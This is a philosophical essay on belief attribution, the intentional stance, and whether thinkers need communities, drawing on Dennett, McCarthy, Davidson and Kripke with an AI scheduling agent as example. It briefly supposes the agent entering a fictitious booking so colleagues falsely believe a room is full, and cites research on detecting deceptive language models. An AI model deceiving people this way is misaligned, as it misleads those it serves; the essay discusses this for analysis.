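# Does attributing beliefs to a system presuppose recognising it as a thinker? The debate and its bearing on AI

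## The question, and four claims that are easily confused

Belief attribution is the practice of explaining or predicting what something does by saying what it believes and wants. People do this with one another, with their dogs, and now with software. For example, a program that schedules an office's meetings might read the shared calendar, find a room booked at nine, and move a meeting to ten. Someone in the office would explain that the program believes the room is taken and wants to avoid a clash. Philosophers have argued for half a century about what this ordinary remark commits the speaker to. Some hold that it already treats the program as a thinker, something that can be right or wrong and that one can ask for reasons. Some also hold that nothing could have beliefs of its own unless it lived among others who treated it as a thinker.

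### Contents, attitudes and attributions

In "believes that the room is taken", the clause after "believes" gives the *propositional content* of the belief, which is true if the room is taken and false if it is free. Robert Brandom, in *A Social Route from Reasoning to Representing*, a chapter of *Articulating Reasons* (2000), adds that such contents are also distinguished by their ability to serve as premises and conclusions of inferences. If the room is taken at nine, another meeting cannot start there then, and a booking in the calendar is a reason to think that the room is taken.

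A *propositional attitude* is a state, such as belief, desire or intention, with a propositional content. Different attitudes can have the same content. The agent might believe that the room is taken or, if its job were to keep the room busy, want the room to be taken. *Attribution* is saying or assuming that a system has an attitude with a certain content, and whoever does this is the attributor. A colleague who deletes an out-of-date booking so that the agent will stop avoiding the room has attributed a belief to the agent, even without saying so.

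Dennett and Haugeland's *Intentionality* (1987) finds three differences between believing something about a thing and ordinary relations such as sitting next to it. First, a belief's identity depends on what it is about, so a belief about a different room would be a different belief, whereas a chair remains the same chair whoever sits on it. Second, a belief can be about something that doesn't exist. The scheduling agent may schedule around a meeting that somebody invented to keep the room free, but nobody can sit next to something that doesn't exist. Third, whether a belief report is true can depend on the words the attributor chooses for the object. If room 4B is the quietest room in the building and the agent moved a meeting out of 4B, then it moved a meeting out of the quietest room. But if the agent believes that 4B is taken, it does not follow that it believes that the quietest room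 is taken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* gives the example of Lois, who believes that Superman is strong. Replacing "Superman" with "Clark Kent" makes that true report false, although both names refer to the same person.

### Original and derived content

Maps and fuel gauges are about things, as beliefs are. *Intentionality* (Speaks, 2007) explains the usual way of distinguishing them from minds. A thing's content is *derived* if some other thing with content explains why it has that content, and *original* otherwise. A coloured block that marks a nine o'clock room booking in an office calendar is about the room because people use it that way, so its content is derived. The person who made the booking also believes that the room is taken at nine, and on the common view the content of that belief doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation.

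The scheduling agent is harder to place. Dennett and Haugeland approach such cases gradually. They start with an encyclopedia, turn it into a question-answering computer, and then consider a chess computer with a goal of sorts, beating its opponent. They find it persuasive at each stage that the machine is still our tool and its content still ours, but they deny that this amounts to an argument. Their main example is a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. When a quarter goes in, the machine enters a certain physical state, which its makers read as "quarter here now". If the machine is moved to Panama, the quarter-balboa, a coin of the same weight, size and metal, puts it into the same state. There, accepting the quarter-balboa is correct and accepting an American quarter is a mistake. Nothing inside the machine has changed, and the purposes of the people around it determine what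 counts as its mistake.

The same applies to the scheduling agent. If a firm whose calendar rows stand for delivery vans installs it unaltered, the state that used to be about a room is now about a van, so its content looks derived. But the approach Dennett and Haugeland find most promising denies that mental representations have original content either, so they are not telling the story to give human beliefs a special status.

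### The four claims

Four claims run together in discussions of what attribution involves:

1. The *treatment claim*: to attribute content to a system is already to treat it as a rational subject.
2. The *dependence claim*: which content an attributor attributes depends on the attributor's own concepts and context.
3. The *community claim*: only members of a group who treat one another as thinkers have original content.
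4. The *reciprocity claim*: only a system that can itself attribute content to others has original content.

The argument for the treatment claim is simple. If we say that an agent believes the room is taken and wants to avoid a clash, we can predict that it will move the meeting only if we assume that it does what its beliefs and desires give it reason to do. Without that assumption, the two attitudes give us no prediction at all. Brandom accordingly holds that when we explain something's behaviour by citing beliefs and desires as reasons for it, we treat it as *sapient*, that is, as capable of understanding. We can say that the needle of a fuel gauge shows that the tank is half empty without treating anything as rational, but this is not a counterexample, because showing, unlike believing and wanting, is not an attitude.

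How strong the treatment claim is depends on what "rational subject" means. In *Conditions of Personhood* (1976), Daniel Dennett describes someone playing against a chess computer, who works out its likely next move by assuming that it has certain information and preferences and deals rationally with them. Dennett calls this the intentional stance, and he is willing to take it, within very narrow limits, even towards a potted ivy that "seeks" the light. *Recognition* means treating something in practice as a thinker that can be right or wrong and can be asked for reasons. This is a good deal more than the chess player's assumption, and nobody asks the ivy for its reasons. The treatment claim is easy to accept if "rational subject" means only what the chess player assumes, but contentious if it means recognition.

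Either way, it leaves the community claim open. One can treat the chess program as rational without supposing that it belongs to any community, as Dennett does. Conversely, someone might hold that only communities have original content and still think that talk of a program's beliefs attributes only derived content, and so does not require the speaker to recognise the program as a thinker.

The dependence claim concerns the attributor. Suppose that the agent's memory holds a resource number and a span of time. The office manager says the agent believes that the room is taken, while the maintenance engineer says it believes that resource 14 is blocked from nine to ten. Each uses the concepts they have and considers what the listener needs to know. If both went home, the state would remain and the agent would still move meetings because of it. So one can grant that the attributor's concepts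 shape the attribution without making the system's states depend on anyone's interpreting them. A surveyor's choice of feet or metres likewise changes the figure but not the mountain, though this comparison is too favourable to the dependence claim. Feet convert exactly into metres, whereas a blocked resource and a taken room are different conditions, since a cleaner may have blocked an empty room. Whether a single content lies behind both reports is a further, serious question.

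The community and reciprocity claims are the closest relatives of the four. Brandom is the best-known defender of the community claim. He grounds it in scorekeeping, the practice of keeping track of what each speaker is committed to and entitled to claim. Donald Davidson defended a version of the reciprocity claim on which a thinker must be able to interpret another's speech. If treating others as thinkers includes attributing contents to them, the community claim implies the reciprocity claim, because every member of such a group attributes contents to the rest. The implication does not run backwards. Imagine a creature that has never belonged to any group and watches a village from a hillside, working out what the villagers believe, while nobody suspects that it exists. It can attribute contents to others, so it passes the test that the reciprocity claim sets. It fails the test that the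 community claim sets, since no one treats it as a thinker. (For a philosopher who thinks that nothing has original content, both claims are true and idle.)

Reciprocity is also distinct from the treatment claim. Dennett defines a second-order intentional system as one to which we attribute beliefs and desires about beliefs and desires. He makes this capacity a condition of being a person, but does not require it before attributing beliefs to a dog. A dog that begs at table may want its supper and expect to get it by begging, yet treat its master only as a machine that produces supper in response. The scheduling agent may likewise attribute no beliefs or desires to the people it invites to meetings. Deception would be better evidence that it does, for example if it entered a fictitious booking so that colleagues would falsely believe the room to be full. Even then, Dennett's caution about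 animals applies. If such entries have always kept people away, the agent may have learned that they have this effect without attributing a belief to anyone.

### Two senses of "presupposes"

The claim that attributing a belief presupposes recognition can mean two things. It can set a condition on *making* the attribution, so that nobody can say or assume that the agent believes the room is taken without recognising the agent as a thinker. Or it can mean that the attribution is *true* only if the agent is a thinker, or only if somebody recognises it as one.

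A condition on attributing beliefs need not be a condition on having them. Nobody can state a fossil's age in years without being able to count, but the fossil had its age before anyone could count. So even if we cannot attribute beliefs without treating the believer as a thinker, it doesn't follow that nothing has beliefs until somebody treats it as one. The reverse inference also fails. A community may be necessary for belief even if an office worker who attributes beliefs to an AI agent has never thought about communities, just as people could truly say there was water in a well before they knew about hydrogen.

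Some philosophers deliberately join the two. Interpretationism is the view that a system has beliefs if and only if it is well interpreted as having them. Its defenders usually mean that an interpreter *could* interpret the system this way, so the scheduling agent running overnight in an empty building is as good a candidate for belief as it was at noon. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes a pure form of the view, on which being interpretable as having certain beliefs is enough for having them, from a supplemented form that adds background conditions. These conditions address an old objection that the pure form may imply that thermometers have beliefs and desires. Dennett adds the condition that attributing beliefs to the system must explain it better than treating it as a physical thing or an artefact does.

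Recent writers on AI still disagree about which sense the intentional stance involves. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) presents it as a pragmatic strategy that assumes nothing about the real nature of the system. On this reading, a successful prediction justifies making the attribution but has no bearing on whether it is true. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) holds that, if we take Dennett's criterion seriously, the usefulness of ascribing agency to AI systems is at least good evidence that they really are intentional agents.

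### Thinking, feeling and moral standing

Recognising something as a thinker is different from recognising it as conscious. Brandom separates sapience from *sentience*, which is awareness in the sense of being awake. Cats are sentient, though they cannot say what follows from what, while thermostats and land mines are not. The definition of recognition does not require a belief that the system is conscious, so one might ask a system for its reasons, and hold it to them, while believing that there is nothing it is like to be that system. Similarly, Millière and Buckner (2026) note in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that some limited form of agency in systems built on language models would not entail that those systems are conscious.

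Moral standing is also a separate matter. Dennett arranges the traditional conditions of personhood in an order of dependence. Rationality, having attitudes and being the object of the intentional stance together form the lowest level. Reciprocity requires these, verbal communication requires reciprocity, and a special sort of consciousness, roughly self-consciousness, requires verbal communication. Moral personhood, which brings rights and responsibilities, requires all of them, and Dennett doubts that they are enough. Treating someone as a person in the sense of the lower conditions need not involve treating them well. Dennett cites the suggestion that a murderer, unlike some who commit manslaughter, treats the victim as a person. Moral concern may also require less than moral personhood does, since many people think that cats deserve it even though cats cannot take part in an argument.

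### Why the answer matters for AI

AI safety researchers already rely on attributing beliefs to AI systems. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that whether a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, deceives strategically or by something like reflex depends on what it believes. The paper adopts a working definition on which a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as an agent with that belief predicts its behaviour well. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) ties intention, agency and deception to belief, and ascribes beliefs to AI systems without committing to the view that they have minds or consciousness. Both papers thus attribute beliefs to systems without recognising them as thinkers. If the community claim is true, and a model belongs to no community of the required kind, the beliefs these researchers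 look for have only derived content, and one can fairly ask whose beliefs a detector has found.

Users are less consistent. *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025) reports an experiment in which people interpreted remarks that clashed with their context. They most often took the remarks as ironic whether the supposed source was a person or an AI, but the source affected their interpretations. The paper concludes that people treat an AI as a partner in communication but do not attribute to it the deeper intentions they would attribute to a human.

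Courts face the question because fraud, mistake and much of criminal law depend on what somebody knew or intended. Suppose the scheduling agent double-books the room and a client walks out. "It knew that the room was taken" may describe the program, or it may be shorthand for what its owners knew or ought to have known, and who pays could depend on which is meant.

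## Attributing beliefs because it predicts behaviour, 1971 to 1991

When an office worker says that the scheduling agent knew the room was taken, her remark explains why the agent moved the meeting and helps her guess what it will do tomorrow. She probably has no theory about its mind. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) argued that this usefulness is all the justification such talk needs. He spent much of the next twenty years answering the complaints that his view counts thermostats as believers and that it makes belief depend on the observer.

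### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett asks how somebody playing against a chess computer might predict its next move. She could take the *physical stance*, which means establishing the machine's exact physical state and using the laws of nature to follow the electricity from her keystroke through the circuits to its reply. This would work in principle, but there are far too many variables to do it in practice. The physical stance is most useful when something breaks. For example, she can use it to predict that a flooded computer won't reply, which she couldn't work out from knowledge of chess or programming.

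She could instead take the *design stance*, ignoring what the machine is made of and assuming that each part does its job. If she has the program, she can work out its next move by following the instructions. The parts may be transistors, arithmetic units or whole routines that generate strategies, depending on how much detail she wants. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, points out that almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But he thought that by 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict in this way.

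Her best hope is then the *intentional stance*. She assumes that the machine works as designed and also that the design is good for winning at chess. She then asks what the most rational move would be, given the machine's goals, the rules and the information it has.

Suppose the computer's bishop could capture her knight, but doing so would let her win a rook. She attributes to the computer the goals of giving checkmate and, short of that, of winning pieces and keeping its own, with a rook worth more than a knight. She also attributes to it the beliefs that it can take the knight and that doing so would cost it the rook. To predict its move from these attitudes, she must also assume that the computer is rational, so that it will put its beliefs together, act on its goals and not take the knight. When several moves are good, she cannot tell which it will choose, but Dennett estimates that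 in a typical position only about half a dozen of the many legal moves have any merit.

Such predictions can easily go wrong. She may be wrong about what information the computer has, or be worse at chess than it is. She may also attribute too much to it. Dennett suggests that her prediction could depend on whether the computer has information about her inability to see four moves ahead, or about her weakness for exchanging knights and bishops.

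In *True Believers*, Dennett proposes attributing to a system the beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose. As a rule, it ought to believe the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available. Attributing a false belief requires a special explanation, which itself consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, the scheduling agent may wrongly believe that the room is taken because it rightly believes that the calendar shows a booking and that bookings are usually genuine.

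### What the attributor must assume

This account supports the treatment claim. In Dennett's example, a mouse can see a cat at the mousehole on the left and cheese at the one on the right. We attribute to it the beliefs that there is a cat to the left and that, if there is, it had better not go left. To predict that it will go right, we must also suppose that it concludes it had better not go left, though it need not recite any logic. We can equally well replace the second belief with a rule that takes the mouse straight from seeing a cat to keeping away, since the prediction is the same.

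We can keep the assumption of rationality despite some failures by starting from perfect rationality and revising downwards. If a creature reasons well about cats and badly about owls, we can describe its reasoning topic by topic. But each exception makes prediction more cumbersome, and with enough of them we are describing how the creature is built. At that point, Dennett says, we have dropped the assumption and moved to the design stance.

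The attributor nevertheless assumes much less than recognition requires. Dennett notes that people take the intentional stance towards chess computers regardless of what the machines are made of, whether they are conscious, and whether they belong to the community of moral agents. The decision is pragmatic, and anyone may decline to take the stance towards the computer and instead "accept its checkmates". The same person can consistently treat the computer as a rational opponent during the game, as a design when improving it and as a physical object when repairing it. By contrast, it would be strange to ask a colleague for his reasons and then drop the question because treating him as a physical object was quicker.

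Dennett imagines a planet whose inhabitants are as unlike us as possible. If natural selection has shaped them, we can work out what they need and what threatens them, attribute beliefs and desires accordingly, and predict what they will do. The argument doesn't require them to know that we exist or to deal with one another. So a system can be an intentional system without recognising anybody or belonging to a community. Since Dennett doubts that anything has original content, this doesn't strictly contradict the community claim, but it suggests that we can explain much of what we call belief without mentioning a community.

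### McCarthy's conditions for machines

John McCarthy, a computer scientist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, reached a similar position in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He started by asking which mental terms a designer could properly apply to which programs. He distinguished the legitimacy of an ascription from its usefulness, so an ascription could be legitimate but almost useless. Ascribing a belief to a machine is *legitimate* when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is *useful* when it helps us understand the machine's structure, explain or predict its behaviour, or repair or improve it.

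Even someone with a complete listing of a program has reasons to attribute beliefs to it. She usually can't observe its state at a given moment, and simulating it may be a billion times too slow. She may want a general statement about its behaviour that no finite number of simulations would give her. She may also be looking for a fault, which McCarthy observes people often diagnose as a false belief before looking for the code responsible. For example, when a user complains that a shared computer won't run his program, the engineer wonders whether the system believes that his quota has run out.

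McCarthy's formal proposal begins with a predicate B(s, p), which holds when the machine in state s believes the sentence p. For a particular machine of known structure, an engineer can simply write such a predicate down. McCarthy thought it impossible to define one that would work for every machine in every environment. He therefore moved up a level, to a predicate β(W, M, B), which holds when B is a good account of the beliefs of machine M in world W. "Good" means that B credits the machine with the beliefs we would expect it to have, whether or not they are true. He gives seven rough criteria:

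- The beliefs include obvious consequences of other beliefs.
- They change in a reasonable way, through observation, communication or inference.
- They are as consistent as possible.
- Together with the machine's goals, they make its behaviour somewhat rational.
- If the machine makes assertions, it believes them, unless we also attribute to it a goal that involves lying.
- Where appropriate, they include beliefs about itself, such as that it doesn't know how to get to Boston.
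- They are no more numerous or changeable than the behaviour and internal changes require.

A machine believes p in state s if it does so according to every reasonably good B. McCarthy treats rationality as one criterion among several and requires only some of it, whereas Dennett starts from it. Under the last criterion, stones have no beliefs, because beliefs would not help explain anything a stone does.

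Because McCarthy attributes beliefs sparingly, he also criticises Dennett's chess player. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* points out that the chess programs of the time had beliefs about particular positions but almost none about chess in general. No program could represent the thought that Black had a weak pawn which White might put under pressure, and this explained many of their mistakes. An opponent who attributed such thoughts to the programs would have predicted their moves badly. The criticism is compatible with the intentional stance, but it shows that we can't work out a machine's beliefs simply by asking what a good human player would believe.

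McCarthy suggests that we might have to consider a machine part of some kind of society in order to ascribe morality to its actions. He sets no such condition on ascribing beliefs to it.

### Do thermostats have beliefs?

McCarthy's first example was a thermostat, chosen partly as a provocation. It turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature and off when it is a degree above. He ascribes to it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and the goal that the room should be OK. He ascribes no other beliefs to it, not even one about whether the heat is on. The thermostat also doesn't understand the concept "too cold", because the structure of the sentence "the room is too cold" belongs to our language.

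Critics argued that if successful prediction were enough for belief, a thermostat would have beliefs, and since it plainly has none, successful prediction is not enough. Dennett accepts that the thermostat would have beliefs and tries to make this less alarming. He first grants it about half a dozen, including, unlike McCarthy, beliefs about whether the boiler is on. He then removes most of their content, because the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. The most we should say is that it believes that some A is too F. Its state concerns this boiler only because somebody attached the device to it.

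Now suppose that engineers improve the device. They give it a camera that can pick out shivering people, a way of being told that the room is cold, and enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December. It also chooses its own fuel and buys from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do without being rebuilt, and makes its states more specifically about heat and this room. Dennett finds no "magic moment" at which it begins to represent the world. The scheduling agent that worked just as well for delivery vans stands near the bottom of this scale. An agent that also read complaints about stuffy meetings and checked who had turned up would stand higher, because it would soon detect the difference if it were switched to vans.

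The scale explains why thermostat beliefs seem so thin, but it doesn't show that they are beliefs. A newborn is not a man, even though there is no exact moment at which a boy becomes one. Dennett's case depends on his further claim that the same principles of interpretation apply along the whole scale, and a critic can accept that the scale is continuous while denying that claim.

Another reply restricts when the intentional stance is worth taking. Dennett considers attributing to a lectern the belief that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and the desire to stay there. These attributions correctly predict that it will stay put, but everyone knew that already and chose them to fit. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, requires what he calls unity. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and no single chemical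 explanation covers just those cases. "It wants food and does what it thinks will get it" explains them all. A thermostat fails this test if one simple mechanism accounts for everything the belief was supposed to explain.

Dennett's discussion of behaviourism gives an example of passing the test. Suppose that a mouse has learned to take four steps and press a bar with its nose, and that someone moves the bar an inch further away. A law connecting the stimulus to bodily movements predicts that the mouse will take four steps and poke its nose into the air. If we say that the mouse wants food and believes that pressing the bar will bring food, we predict a fifth step, which Dennett is confident the mouse would take.

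Under this rule, there is little reason to take the intentional stance towards a single thermostat. But McCarthy noticed that thermostats measure temperature in many different ways, while the same description in terms of beliefs applies to all of them. Someone who had to predict the behaviour of unfamiliar thermostats of various kinds would therefore gain something from that description.

### In the eye of the beholder?

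If the intentional stance is justified only where simpler methods do worse, whether a system has beliefs seems to depend on which methods the observer has. A thermostat might then count as a believer for a householder but not for an engineer. Dennett's early definition suggests this reading, since it makes something an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of somebody trying to predict it. In 1971 he dismissed the question whether the chess computer *really* had beliefs, because calling them "belief-analogues" would not change any prediction. By 1981 he held that any system whose behaviour the strategy predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer in the fullest sense. This made predictive success the test of whether an attribution was true, so the worry that belief depends on the observer became more serious.

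Robert Nozick pressed the objection with a story about Martians who are such good physicists that they can predict everything we do from the motions of particles. They no more need the intentional stance to predict us than an engineer needs it to predict a thermostat. Would we then have no beliefs from their point of view?

Dennett answers that anyone is free to take the stance or not, but that its success or failure would be an objective fact. The Martians can predict the exact finger movements with which a stockbroker orders 500 shares. If they don't see that countless other movements or ways of placing the order would have had the same effect on the market, they have missed something real. Dennett then imagines a human and a Martian competing to predict what follows a telephone call. A woman answers and learns that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner and will pick up some wine.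 The human listener predicts that within the hour a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian can make the same prediction only by calculating every junction and near collision on the way, and cannot understand how the human did it with so little information.

The story shows that attributing beliefs to a system can make its behaviour much easier to predict. Whether this is evidence that the system really has those beliefs is a further question, since a convenient fiction can also make prediction easier.

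### Patterns and compression

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) answers it with pictures made of dots. A computer prints ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black with ten white to form five black bars, and adds noise by switching some of the dots at random. Dennett made six such pictures, with noise ranging from one to fifty per cent.

One can always transmit a picture as a bit map, which lists the dots in order and takes 900 bits, one for each dot. The cleanest picture takes fewer bits if one states the rule for the bars and then lists the exceptions. It has one per cent noise, which means nine exceptions among the 900 dots. Ten bits are enough to give the position of each, so the exceptions take 90 bits and the rule a few more. At about ten per cent noise, listing exceptions one by one no longer saves bits, but a more efficient code can still describe a picture with 25 per cent noise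 in roughly 730 bits. At fifty per cent, the bars have disappeared and knowing the rule no longer reduces the number of bits needed.

Dennett takes his standard from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a series as random if no description of it is appreciably shorter than the series itself. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Creatures with other senses may be blind to the bars and see patterns that we miss, but all these patterns exist regardless of who sees them. Observers enter the definition only because a pattern is something an observer *could* pick up.

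Dennett gets from dots to beliefs through the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off and change together in steps. A cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on at the next step, one with exactly two stays as it is, and any other will be off. This rule is the grid's whole physics, so anyone taking the physical stance can predict the grid perfectly. Some arrangements of cells can carry out any computation, and an arrangement of about ten trillion cells could play chess. Anyone who recognised it as a chess player could forecast its behaviour by looking for a good move, instead of calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. The forecast might fail if the program played badly or stray cells damaged it, but it would take far less calculation. Dennett thinks we avoid as much calculation when we predict that somebody will duck if we throw a brick at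 him.

This is a good answer to the charge that belief is in the eye of the beholder. The philosopher Richard Rorty, as Dennett presents him, might say that people who explain one another by beliefs only encourage each other to see success. Astrologers do that too, but Dennett remarks that people have got rich only by selling astrological patterns, never by betting on them. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, by contrast, held that beliefs are real only if the brain contains a matching pattern of structures. Dennett replies that behaviour can show an order that no single process contains in pure form, because many small effects may together produce a sharply defined pattern.

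However, this standard is easy to meet, because a description only has to be shorter than the bit map. A thermostat switches on and off in a regular way, so "it turns on the heat when it believes the room is too cold" describes its record much more briefly than a list of every switching. By this standard, the thermostat's pattern is real too. Excluding it would require comparing the description with its best rival, here a plain statement of the two temperatures, as some mathematical versions of the stance later did. Suñé and Martínez have since proposed another criterion, which they derive from conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces one set of data when given another.

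Dennett also leaves the observer a larger role than "whether or not anyone can concoct it" suggests. Two people may find different patterns in the same data. Jones uses a simple rule and tolerates many errors, while Brown uses a complicated rule and makes fewer. Both can win money by betting on what comes next, and neither pattern is the only real one. When they interpret a woman called Ella, they agree about most of what she believes and wants, but Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Jones can count the case as noise, just as Brown did when he wrongly predicted her dinner order. Over the years they may do equally well. Dennett concludes that there need not be a deeper fact about which of them has described her real beliefs, in which case the observer can choose either description.

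Davidson had compared rival interpretations to Fahrenheit and Celsius, two scales for one temperature. Dennett rejects the comparison because Jones and Brown make different bets. McCarthy doubted that any system of practical interest would have two radically different but equally good ascriptions, just as a long coded message almost never has two sensible solutions. If one did, his rule would attribute only what the two ascriptions agreed on, which would not include Ella's intention to kill herself. So the pattern account makes it objective that Ella has beliefs, but it can leave open whether she has the intention that matters most.

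### Who does the attributing

The Martians in Dennett's story make predictions, and one of them enters a contest against a human, so it must take its opponent to have beliefs and a wish to win. Dennett concludes that beings who observe, theorise and communicate can't avoid taking the intentional stance towards themselves, even if they never take it towards us.

Dennett had made a related remark in 1971. He wrote that not every intentional system can talk, but that without those that can "there would be no ascribing beliefs", and no theorising or predicting either. This is debatable, since a chess program that looks for its opponent's best reply comes close to predicting a rational agent without using language. Dennett didn't develop the remark, and went on to discuss how communication evolved. Brandom later used it in his argument that only communities have content of their own.

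## Davidson and Kripke on why a thinker needs other thinkers, 1975 to 1992

Dennett was willing to attribute beliefs to a dog begging at the table, whether or not the dog attributed any to its master. Donald Davidson agreed with Dennett that we find out what a creature believes by interpreting it, that we must find it largely rational in order to do so, and that a state nobody could interpret would not be a thought. But he denied that dogs have beliefs, arguing in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and again in "Rational Animals" (1982) that a believer must itself interpret the speech of others.

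### The argument from error

Davidson's argument has four steps:

1. To have a belief, a creature must understand that it might be mistaken.
2. To understand this, it must have the concept of belief, that is, of a state that can be true or false whatever its owner thinks.
3. A creature can get this concept only by interpreting the speech of others.
4. So only a creature that interprets the speech of others has beliefs.

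"Rational Animals" supports the first two steps with an example about surprise. A woman believes there is a coin in her pocket, empties the pocket and finds none. To be surprised, she must notice that things are not as she had believed, which is a thought about her own belief. Davidson claims only that a creature with any beliefs must be open to some surprises of this kind, not that every false belief leads to one.

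His reason for step 3 is that interpreting people gives us a use for the contrast between what somebody believes and what is true. Suppose a visitor says that the meeting room is free when her host can see people sitting in it. The host can make sense of her remark only by supposing that she believes something false. In "Thought and Talk", Davidson held that only interpretation forces this contrast on us. By "Rational Animals" he was more cautious. He could not think of another way to reach the idea of objective truth, but admitted that he did not know how to prove there was none. Brandom, who accepted much of the conclusion, thought that Davidson had supplied only the form of an argument.

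The first two steps concern the believer alone and support none of the four claims. They imply that a believer can think about its own beliefs, but not that it has ever met anyone. Step 3 introduces other people, and the conclusion is a version of the reciprocity claim in which attributing content to others requires language. Laurier (2001), in *Non-Conceptually Contentful Attitudes in Interpretation*, further concludes from Davidson's view that only a community whose members can interpret one another could be a community of thinkers. This is close to the community claim, but it doesn't follow from the four steps, because the watcher on the hillside could satisfy those steps by interpreting what the villagers say.

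Davidson accepted the treatment and dependence claims for different reasons. He argued that an interpreter has to assume that the people she interprets are largely rational, and that she can apply only her own standards of rationality.

Davidson's argument is about what it takes to have beliefs, so it allows us to go on attributing them to things that have none. Somebody who doesn't know how a heat-seeking missile works, to use his example, might say that it wants to destroy an aeroplane and believes that turning left will bring it closer. An engineer can give a better explanation. We have no better explanation of what dogs do, so we keep attributing beliefs to them. Dennett would say that if these attributions reliably predict what a dog does, the dog is a believer. For Davidson, their success shows only that we know too little about dogs to explain their behaviour in a better way.

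### Triangulation

The argument from error does not explain why a belief is about one thing and not another. Suppose a dog's mouth waters whenever a bell rings. We say the dog is responding to the bell, but it responds just as regularly to the vibrating air beside its head and to the activity of the nerves in its ears. In "The Second Person" (1992), Davidson asks why we choose the bell. He answers that we respond to bells too. We find the ringings similar to one another, we find the dog's responses similar, and we connect the two.

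When a child learns the word "table" from her mother, light from the table reaches both the child's eyes and the mother's. They also respond to each other, since the mother hears the word, looks where the child is looking, and praises or corrects her. The causes of their responses, traced backwards, meet at the table. Davidson called this *triangulation*, after the method of finding an object's distance by sighting it from two places. He argued that with only one creature, nothing would make its response about the table rather than the light or the nerve endings.

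Two dogs chasing a cat respond to the cat and to each other, but Davidson would not have credited them with beliefs about it. He thought that having beliefs also requires each creature to take the other to be responding to the same thing, and that they must talk to do this. If he is right that thought begins in this way, we have an argument for the community claim, although the community could be as small as two. The watcher on the hillside would then have no thoughts, because no one has ever responded to her.

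This argument has two difficulties. First, the causes of the two responses may meet in more than one place. If a lamp lights the table, they also meet at the lamp. To exclude the lamp, we have to say that mother and child group tables together and ignore differences in lighting. Their shared sense of similarity then does much to determine what they are responding to, which Davidson thought the meeting point determined. Second, a single creature can see a table and bump into it, and the causes of these two responses also meet at the table. Davidson could reply that this lets *us* identify what the creature is responding to but gives the creature no idea that its response might be wrong. That may be true, but triangulation then depends on the argument from error and can't make up for a weakness in that argument.

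### Crusoe and our criteria

Saul Kripke presented an argument for a different connection between thinkers and communities in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He said the argument had struck him when reading Wittgenstein, but he didn't quite endorse it, so commentators usually attribute it to "Kripke's Wittgenstein".

A woman who has only ever added small numbers is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic asks what makes this the right answer, given what she has meant by "plus" until now. Perhaps she meant *quus*, a function that agrees with addition for all the sums she has done but gives 5 for larger numbers. Her past answers fit both functions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains why it would not satisfy the sceptic to reply that she was always disposed to answer 125. Her dispositions are finite, so they do not settle what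 she means for numbers too long for her to add. She may also be disposed to make mistakes. If she regularly answers 10 when asked for 6 + 5, someone who infers her meaning from her answers must say that she means some function other than addition, not that she is adding badly.

The puzzle applies to beliefs as well as words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* quotes Paul Boghossian's point that the sceptic's arguments rely only on features of content, not on what has the content. If they work against the meaning of "plus", they work against beliefs too. Every move the scheduling agent has made fits the rules "avoid double bookings" and "avoid double bookings until 2040" equally well.

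Kripke's Wittgenstein concedes that no fact about the woman settles what she means. He asks when we may say "she means addition" and what use saying it is to us, rather than what makes it true. We may say it if she gives the answers we are inclined to give often enough. Kripke's example is a grocer who reads "five red apples" on a slip and counts out five apples aloud. The customer may then say that the grocer means five by "five", and can rely on him in future.

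Kripke concludes that if we think of Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, as following rules, we are "taking him into our community" and applying our criteria to him. He denies that Crusoe's isolation means he cannot follow a rule.

Kripke's remark about Crusoe concerns the attributor. If a ship's crew watched through a telescope as Crusoe cut notches in a post to count his goats, they would be entitled to say that he was adding, provided his totals agreed with theirs. Crusoe wouldn't need to notice the ship, and nothing about him would change when the sailors started counting along. Humphrey (1996), in *Kripke's Wittgenstein and the Impossibility of Private Language*, explains the passage by distinguishing an individual who is physically isolated from one whom we consider in isolation. Only the second cannot follow rules, and we could consider a Londoner in isolation too, by looking at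 what she is inclined to say without comparing it with what anyone else would say.

The passage therefore supports the dependence claim, because the sailors' inclinations provide the standard. It also partly supports the treatment claim, since the sailors treat Crusoe as someone who can get a sum right or wrong. It does not support the claim that Crusoe needs companions, or imply that he really follows rules when nobody is watching. Kripke's Wittgenstein has given up looking for such a fact and asks only when we are entitled to say that someone follows a rule.

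Many critics nevertheless took Kripke to be arguing that rules can exist only in communities, which is much harder to defend. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simon Blackburn pointed out that a community's dispositions are also finite, so everyone's answers together still fit a function like quus. If Crusoe can't distinguish what seems right to him from what is right, neither can a community. Blackburn also suggested that Crusoe could check his practice against signs he had made earlier. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker held that a practice requires regularity over time, which one person can provide. Azzouni likewise argues in *The Rule-Following Paradox and the Impossibility of Private Rule-Following* that solitary people could do mathematics even if Kripke's objections to dispositions succeed. These are good replies to the community claim, but they don't refute the remark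 about what we do when we describe Crusoe.

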